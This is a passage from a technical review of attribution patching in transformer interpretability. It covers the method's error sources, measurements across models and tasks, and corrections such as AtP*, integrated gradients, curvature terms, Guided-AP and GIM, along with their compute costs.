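Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer. When it didn't, he blamed layer normalization, which he called "particularly thorny". Normalization cancels any change in the stream's length, so the part of a patch that points along the stream adds nothing to the estimate. A small patch rarely points that way, but a patch that replaces the whole stream can. Suppose a patch replaces (3, 4) in the toy model with (4, 3). X's logit rises from 6 to 8, and the estimated change is 2.24, close to the true change of 2. If the patch inserts (8, 6) instead, normalization turns it into the same vector, so the logit again rises to 8, but the estimate doubles to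 4.48.

### The first test on edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the method to edges. An edge is the output of one component as read by a particular later component, so patching an edge changes only that later component's input. The paper compares the estimates with exact patches on the docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions.

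The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the exact effects had almost the same standard deviation. Noisy estimates produce a slope well below 1 even if they are too small as often as they are too large.

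Attribution patching did overestimate the effects of the edges with the largest estimates, which the team examined one by one. They moved each edge's activation gradually from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the corrupted one and recorded how the score changed. The curve was concave, rising quickly at first and then flattening. The true effect depends on the average slope along this path, but attribution patching uses only the slope at the start, so its estimate is too large. For the most extreme edge, the corrupted activation slightly raised the logit difference, and the estimated rise was larger. The other outliers had curves of the same shape, but selecting the edges with the largest estimates makes overestimates more likely to appear.

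Despite these errors, attribution patching was good at finding circuits. ACDC, a competing method, patches edges exactly and repeatedly removes those that hardly matter, which takes many runs. Syed and colleagues instead ranked all edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and kept the top ones. They compared both methods' circuits with those earlier researchers had found for IOI, the docstring task and Greater-Than, where a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Attribution patching recovered the known circuits best on average and on two of the three tasks. ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its score.

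An approximation can beat exact patching at finding circuits because the task requires only a rough ordering of edges. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had an estimate with an absolute value above 0.25. The known circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues point out, so a method may lose points for finding an edge that the known circuit wrongly omits. They got better results still by using attribution patching to rank and prune edges, then running ACDC on those that remained.

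Attribution patching can't use KL divergence from the unpatched output as its metric. That divergence has its minimum value of zero on the unpatched run, where its gradient is also zero, so every estimate is zero.

### The same patches without normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues tested Nanda's suspicion directly, using GPT-2 models without layer normalization. They compared attribution patching estimates with exact patches in the original GPT-2 Small, the normalization-free version and the fine-tuned control. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where Nanda's estimates had been worst. They used 480 IOI prompts with varying names, places and objects, paired each with versions that ordered the names differently, and measured a normalized logit difference.

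The difference for each layer was the control's total absolute error over all token positions minus the normalization-free model's total, so a positive value would mean that removing normalization reduced the error. Averaged over the twelve layers, the difference was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. That average is only about one standard error below zero, so removing normalization made no detectable difference.

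Baroni and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. The normalization-free model still has the attention softmax, and replacing a whole residual stream changes where many later heads attend. The result covers only one task and one kind of patch, the largest available. They did not test patches to single heads, where the error is smaller and normalization may still cause much of it. Removing normalization makes direct logit attribution exact, but this result shows that it doesn't do the same for attribution patching.

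### Errors in models of up to 9 billion parameters

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported larger measurements in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, testing five model families, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. Their score was the log-probability of the correct next token. For IOI they swapped names in the prompt, and for Greater-Than and factual recall they replaced one early token with a random one.

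Their main measure is the top-5 relative error. They take the five components with the largest exact effects, average the absolute errors of their estimates, and divide by the range of the exact effects, from the lowest to the highest. If the exact effects run from −1 to 3 and the estimates for the top five are off by 0.8 on average, the error is 20%. The uncorrected method had these errors:

| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
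|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | – | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The table omits Zhang and Wang's figure for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than because they describe the task, in a footnote, as incompatible with the model's tokenizer.

Errors don't grow steadily with model size. Llama-3.1-8B has about the same error as GPT-2 Small on IOI and less than half its error on Greater-Than. The task matters more, and factual recall has the largest error in every model that Zhang and Wang tested on both it and at least one other task. Random tokens may explain part of this, since they disturb a sentence more than a swapped name does, but Greater-Than also used random tokens and had lower errors.

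An error of 69% is so large that a method estimating zero for every head could do better. If the five largest exact effects were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the smallest effect of any head were 0, that method would have a top-5 error of 66%. The estimates for factual recall in Pythia-410M may therefore contain little information about how much the most important heads matter.

Most heads are estimated far better than that. Zhang and Wang also calculated the error of each component relative to its own effect and took the median:

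| What the patch replaces | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| A neuron's value before its activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| A neuron's value after its activation function | 4.3% | – |
| The whole residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% |

The pattern matches Nanda's expectation that attribution patching would work for head outputs but not for the residual stream. However, the median error describes a typical head, which has little effect on the output. The median head in Pythia-410M was off by 4%, but on the same kind of prompts the five most important heads had an average error of 69% of the range. A researcher who judges the method by its median error will therefore trust it too much for the heads that matter most.

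The error also depends on the type of patch. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for a head was 7% with random tokens, 16% when the replacement activation came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% when the head's output was set to zero. Patching a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split an activation into many small, separate parts, makes only a small change to the stream. For about 2,500 such features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or better.

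### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mostly from the response of the downstream network, meaning all the later layers that read the patched activation, rather than from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. If the activation function were the cause, one could correct the estimate with little compute and without looking at the rest of the model. Across three model families, the curvature of the final score was between 2 and 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a neuron's own curvature did not predict how curved the model's response to it was. Using the local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

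Patching an attention head replaces its output, and there is no activation function between that output and the residual stream, so any nonlinearity in the response must come from later heads, MLP layers, normalization or the output softmax. For neurons, the paper's other results suggest that much of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function. Setting a neuron's input to a new value has the same effect as setting its output to the matching value, so the two estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through that activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, which has the same number of measurements for both, the median error was 35.4% with the activation function included and 6.2% without it.

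Zhang and Wang's comparison of output scores supports this reading. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the last layer, so the 33% logit error can hardly come from a long chain of later computation. The output softmax seems to add a few percentage points, although the confidence intervals overlap.

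The local formula may also have failed for a simpler reason. By the chain rule, a neuron's own contribution to the curvature is

gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's output × f″(z)

where z is the neuron's input and f its activation function. The formula that Zhang and Wang tested uses f″(z) without the gradient. It therefore measures a change in the neuron's output and not in the log-probability, and it assigns the same curvature to a neuron that strongly affects the answer as to one that doesn't affect it at all. That alone could explain a correlation near zero. Their finding about the downstream network is convincing for heads, but for neurons much of the error looks local, and researchers can avoid it by patching after the activation function.

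### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also propose a way to find bad estimates without running the exact patches. Their reliability score divides the size of the first omitted term by the size of the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A score near 0 means that the omitted curvature is small. A score near 1 means that it is as large as the estimate, so the estimate could be far too large or have the wrong sign. Computing the full matrix H is infeasible for a large model, but the score needs only the product of H and δ, which takes one more backward pass.

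In the toy model, R is 0.36 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.46 for N. The actual errors, relative to the estimates, are 0.40, 0.19 and 0.04. R is close to the actual error for A and B but far too high for N, because it leaves out the remainder, which cancels N's curvature. Zhang and Wang give a bound on the remainder that depends on how quickly the curvature changes along the patch. When they estimated this rate from three points on the path, the bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions in GPT-2 clustered in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest.

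False alarms are common in real models too. Among 3,600 measurements on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. It follows that about one in six of all estimates was off by more than half, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more reliable when it is below the threshold than when it is above it.

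Over the whole range of thresholds, its AUROC (the chance that a bad estimate scores higher than a good one) was 0.70. Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of the patch and by the size of the true effect. Outside the lowest quarter, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every model they tested, so the low overall AUROC seems to come from components that barely matter.

On 50 IOI prompts, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads with exact patches would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold of 0.3, so the head would be flagged, but the score understates the error. Half the curvature, the first term that attribution patching omits, accounts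 for only 0.23 of the missing 0.59, leaving 0.36 for the higher-order remainder.

### Ranking and magnitude

Many researchers use attribution patching only to decide which components to examine, and for that purpose the order matters more than the sizes. Zhang and Wang compared the two rankings of all heads by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of head pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They also counted how many of the five most important heads were among the five largest estimates:

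| Model and task | Top-5 relative error | Top five heads found | Rank correlation over all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 17% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 78% | 0.41 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 36% | 74% | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 47% | 0.72 |

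A rank correlation of 0.35 means that about two thirds of all pairs are in the right order, and 0.72 means that 86% are. Zhang and Wang call this a strong ranking, which is a generous description of 0.35, since guessing would get half the pairs right.

The rank correlation is also a poor indicator of whether the method finds the important heads. It is highest for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the method finds fewer than half of the top five heads, and lowest for IOI in Pythia-410M, where the method finds four of the five. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and in most pairs both heads have tiny effects, so their order doesn't matter but still affects the correlation. The rank correlation also compares scores averaged over prompts, while the share of heads found seems to be computed for each prompt and then averaged. A ranking based on many prompts can therefore be useful even when the rankings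 from single prompts aren't.

Attribution patching can also fail to rank components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) studies two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It measures exact effects by replacing the attention output of one layer at a time with its value under an altered instruction and recording the change in the model's loss. The attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5 were mostly too small, the opposite of what Syed and colleagues reported for edges. Where the altered instruction swapped a direction word, the estimates for four layers were close to zero although the exact effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation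 only to 0.25, so they were not the only cause of the low correlation.

Averaging over more prompts reduces the error only if the errors on different prompts cancel, and they often don't. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a small test on GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well, and the errors tended to have the same sign. More prompts would therefore make the estimates for these four components more stable without removing their error.

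## Corrections to attribution patching and what they cost

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect from the slope of the output at a single point. Researchers have tried to reduce its error by recomputing part of the model exactly, averaging the slope over several points, replacing the slope with other rules, adding a curvature term, or patching a few components exactly and correcting the rest. Most of these methods take more compute than the plain estimate. The alternative is exact patching, which takes one forward pass per component and has no approximation error.

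### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a variant of attribution patching, to catch important components that the plain estimate puts near zero. Many of these are queries and keys that feed an attention weight close to 0 or 1, where the gradient almost vanishes. AtP\* inserts the new query or key, recomputes the softmax, and relies on the gradient only from the attention weights onward:

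estimate = sum over positions k of (new weight(k) − old weight(k)) × gradient of the score with respect to weight(k)

In the "Aunt Sally" example with one mention and an attention score of 10, the plain gradient predicts a loss of 0.03 when the score falls to 0. Recomputing the softmax lowers the weight on "Sally" from 99.97% to 12%, so the estimate becomes 0.88 × 10 = 8.8, which is the true loss. In a real model some error remains, because the estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. Recomputing the softmax for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

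Cancellation can also hide a component. Suppose a head raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which computes the estimate once for every layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, dropping the later layer gives 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01, so the result is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the head no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop needs one more backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results.

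Kramár and colleagues ranked the components of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters by their estimated effects, then measured the true effects by patching components in that order. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order or in blocks, and AtP\* missed even fewer important components. For attention on a factual prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop corrected the rankings of a few neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low, but it helped less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another.

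These results concern ranks, not the size of the error. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\* and found that it lowered the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. For neurons patched before their activation function, it lowered the error only from 35.2% to 33.8%.

### A bound on missed components

No estimate is guaranteed to find every important component, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check. They patch a random set of components together, record the change in the score, and repeat this with many sets. They estimate each component's effect as the average change over sets that include it minus the average over sets that don't. A t-test then checks whether the true effect could be as large as some threshold θ. The smallest θ that the test can rule out for every component outside the ranking's top K is an upper bound on the effects of those components,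 at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

On a single pair of prompts, with the top 1,024 components set aside, the bound came close fairly early in the sampling to the largest effect that AtP\* had missed. Over a distribution of prompts, the check took much less compute than patching 1,024 components exactly on every pair. The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. Where they interact, its estimates are biased, and the bias grows with the share of components in each sampled set.

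### Averaging gradients along the patch

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the starting point with the average slope over the whole patch:

estimate = δ · average of ∇M(a + tδ) for t from 0 to 1

The estimate from averaging gradients along the patch approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the toy model, removing component A lowers X's logit by 3.57. A single gradient gives an estimate of 2.56, while averaging two gradients, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the patch, gives 3.58.

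This version of integrated gradients takes at least ten times as much compute as the exact patching it approximates. Each component has its own path, so ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes.

The edge version, EAP-IG, avoids this by moving everything together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for edge attribution patching (EAP), mainly to deal with gradients that are zero at the starting point. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score of a component c as

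estimate(c) = (a′(c) − a(c)) · (1/m) × sum over k from 0 to m − 1 of ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂a(c)

where a(c) and a′(c) are its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, z and z′ are the embeddings of those prompts, L is the output score and m is the number of steps. Because the gradient at a blended input is not zero, the method also works with KL divergence, which plain attribution patching can't use. It needs m forward and backward passes however many edges the model has. On GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang timed it at 4.9 seconds for all 32,491 edges, against 1.6 seconds for EAP.

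Moving components together also changes what the method estimates, because it divides the effect of removing them jointly among them. Suppose A and B in the toy model shrink to zero at the same rate while N stays fixed. X's logit falls from 6 to 0 as the first coordinate falls from 3 to 0, an average slope of 2, so A gets credit for 4 and B for 2. These credits sum to the full drop of 6, whereas removing A alone lowers the logit by 3.57 and removing B alone lowers it by 1.53.

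### Propagation rules in place of gradients

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) still uses a single backward pass, but it replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules that distribute an output score backward through a network. Many of these rules conserve the total score from one layer to the next.

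For a neuron with input z and activation function f, one common rule of this family replaces the slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. This rule can be exact for setting the input to zero but less accurate than the gradient for replacing it with another value. For example, GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, outputs 0.35 at z = 0.5. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.35, which the ratio predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts 0.43. But if a patch raises the input from 0.5 to 1, the output rises by 0.50, and the gradient predicts 0.43 while the ratio predicts only 0.35.

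RelP's largest reported gain is in GPT-2 Large on indirect object identification (IOI). For MLP outputs, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and RelP had 0.956. RelP also did better on the residual stream, where attribution patching also fails badly. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. A high correlation doesn't mean the estimated sizes are right, since estimates that were all twice the true size would still correlate perfectly.

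### Adding the curvature

The first term that attribution patching leaves out is half the curvature, ½δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang simply add it:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Like the reliability score, the formula needs only the product of H and δ. One backward pass gives the gradient g. The code keeps the record of that computation, forms the number g · δ, and runs a second backward pass to differentiate it, which gives Hδ. Multiplying by δ again gives the curvature. In the toy model, the results are:

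| Removed component | True change in X's logit | Gradient only | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.57 | −2.56 | −3.48 |
| B | −1.53 | −1.28 | −1.51 |
| N | +4.00 | +3.84 | +5.61 |

The correction works well for A and B and makes N much worse. N's patch is large, and the curvature at its starting point is a poor guide to the curvature further along. The multi-step version deals with this by splitting the patch:

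1. Divide δ into K equal steps s = δ/K and start from the original activation a.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current activation and add g · s to the estimate.
3. Differentiate g · s to get Hs, and add ½ s · Hs.
4. Move the activation by s and repeat until all K steps are done.

The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. With five steps, the estimate for N is 4.14, close to the true 4.00. Each step requires two backward passes.

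Zhang and Wang tested the correction with the top-5 relative error, the average error for the five most important heads as a share of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
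| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

The improvement is large in most models for IOI but very small for factual recall, where the plain estimates are worst. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The paper's text gives reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads, but those figures are for the median head, which has little effect on the output. On the top-5 measure, one step lowers the error by 4% to 62% in twelve of the thirteen cases where it helps. In the thirteenth, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, the error falls from 7.41% to 0.62%, but a footnote describes that task as incompatible with the model's tokenizer.

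Better estimates improved the ranking near the top but barely changed the rank correlation over all heads. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, five steps raised the share of the true top five heads that were found from 70% to 83%. On IOI, attribution patching had ranked head L4H11 27th. One step moved it up to 12th, but its corrected score of 0.40 is still about half of its true effect.

Integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect with more steps, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the accuracy ceiling. Yet on Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. On factual recall, it agrees with the five-step correction to within half a percentage point, but both remain far from the exact measurement. A likely explanation is that the exact patches and the gradients didn't measure quite the same intervention. The curve along the patch could also be too jagged for a few dozen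 steps to capture. In either case, a better treatment of smooth curvature would not remove the rest of the error.

### One backward pass for how many components?

Zhang and Wang present the correction as practical for large models because it needs only one more backward pass. For a single component that is correct. To cover all components at once, they describe putting every patch into δ, computing Hδ once and reading off each component's share. But the share of component i is then

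½ × sum over all components j of δ(i)ᵀ H(i, j) δ(j)

This sum includes i's interactions with every other component, as if they were all patched together. In the toy model, patching A and B in the same pass changes A's correction from −0.92 to −1.38 and the estimate to −3.94. These interactions can be large in real models. Zhang and colleagues measured them among the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head, the square root of the sum of its squared interaction terms was 77 times as large as its own curvature.

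Isolating a component's effect therefore requires a separate second backward pass for that component. The close match with per-head integrated gradients suggests that the top-5 errors above come from separate passes. But a researcher with enough compute for two backward passes per component could instead run one forward pass per component, which gives the exact effect.

Timings confirm this. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. In the table, the error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, and the time is in seconds per layer. The curvature correction and integrated gradients treated only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates:

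| Method | Error, IOI | Time, IOI | Error, factual recall | Time, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| The same, ranked by AtP\* | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
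| Integrated gradients, eight steps | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching did for all 14,336. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one curvature product took about as much compute as 15 exact patches.

### A few exact measurements

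Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, has the lowest error in the table apart from exhaustive patching. It uses exact patches on some components to learn how attribution patching goes wrong, then corrects the estimates for the components it doesn't patch. This works because the errors follow patterns. Four components accounted for 80% of the total error in the test on GPT-2, and errors often share a sign.

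On a single prompt, the method runs 256 exact patches per layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight randomly chosen neurons from each. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The method then adds the median error of the 64 randomly chosen neurons to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, adding the median would shift the other estimates by 0.03, but adding the mean would shift them by 0.12 because of one unusual neuron. The median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

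The random sample matters too. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the total error rose in eight of nine cases and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma.

Compared with spending the same runtime on exact patches alone, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons per layer, so the method patched only 1% of them. The error was already small, because a single neuron's effect is nearly linear. Both approaches also found almost all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is in estimating the sizes of the many smaller effects. The errors only tend to share a sign, and at least three quarters of them did so in about half of the Gemma cases.

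Guided-AP corrects each component's mean estimate over many prompts, using errors already measured for that component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the gradient estimates' errors for each measured head, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error of the means by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so the errors are concentrated in a small share of them. Averaging the measured effects directly, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times more error than the correction.

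The same procedure raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because it measures a head on prompts where the head's estimate is large, and the error on those prompts may not be typical of the rest. Where the correction helps, the team projects that it becomes worth the extra compute after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, exact patches are the better use of compute.

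### Why the best circuit method does worse on single heads

The results for GIM's interaction-aware gradients seem to contradict the rest of this evidence. GIM freezes normalization divisors, flattens the attention softmax in the backward pass and halves the gradient at products. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025; also titled *GIM*) reports that it averaged 2.13 over eleven model-task pairs on the circuit benchmark *MIB*, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. But when Zhang and Wang measured the errors for single heads, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its top-5 error was 55%, three times that of attribution patching.

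The two tests intervene differently. Zhang and Wang patch one head and leave the rest of the model alone. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the activations on all the others at once, and measures how well the remaining circuit performs. It repeats this for circuits of several sizes and reports the area under the curve of performance against circuit size, where higher is better. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit without harmful edges can outperform the full model.

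If the benchmark rewarded accurate single effects, exact patching of each edge would win. Edin and colleagues list its scores for three cases, and Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction on the same ones:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
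| Curvature correction, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching performs slightly better in GPT-2 and clearly worse in Qwen, although its single-edge errors are zero by definition. On the multiple-choice task, it does no better than EAP.

The prompt that mentions Aunt Sally twice shows how this can happen. Deleting one mark has an effect of 0.5, and deleting both has an effect of 7.2. A method that scores each mark by its exact single effect may therefore drop both, leaving a circuit that no longer produces the answer. GIM's softmax change gives each mark a score of 2.6. This greatly overestimates the effect of a single deletion but makes the circuit more likely to keep both marks.

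Edin and colleagues say that an estimate should target the joint effect if the intervention would change several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect otherwise. GIM always targets the joint effect. Its advantage also depends on how the benchmark selects edges. On a second measure, which ranks edges by absolute size regardless of whether they help or hurt, GIM performs about as well as EAP-IG, so it may be especially good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

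### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| How much does this one component matter? | Exact patching | One forward pass |
| Which components matter most on this prompt? | AtP\*, then exact patches for the top candidates | One backward pass per layer, plus one forward pass per candidate |
| How large is every neuron's effect on this prompt? | Guided-AP | A few hundred exact patches per layer |
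| What is each head's average effect over thousands of prompts? | Attribution patching with Guided-AP's learned corrections | About 1,600 exact patches in advance, then the plain estimate |
| Which set of edges produces the behavior together? | GIM or EAP-IG, then a test of the whole circuit | One backward pass for GIM, several for EAP-IG |

When there are many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend recomputing the softmax for attention but leaving out GradDrop. For neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching, which is already accurate if the researcher patches after the activation function. The result for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B is a reason to check a few heads on new prompts when using the learned corrections.

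Whole layers and residual streams are different because their patches are large and few. A model with 32 layers needs only 32 exact patches per token position, but RelP becomes attractive when a long prompt multiplies that number.

Every method in the table except plain ablation needs a contrasting prompt, and the choice of prompt can change the circuit the method finds. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues, a different group, rank heads without one. For each task, they compute gradients for 100 prompts with five paraphrases each and look for directions that the gradients share. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, so the approach suits behaviors that have no natural contrasting prompt.
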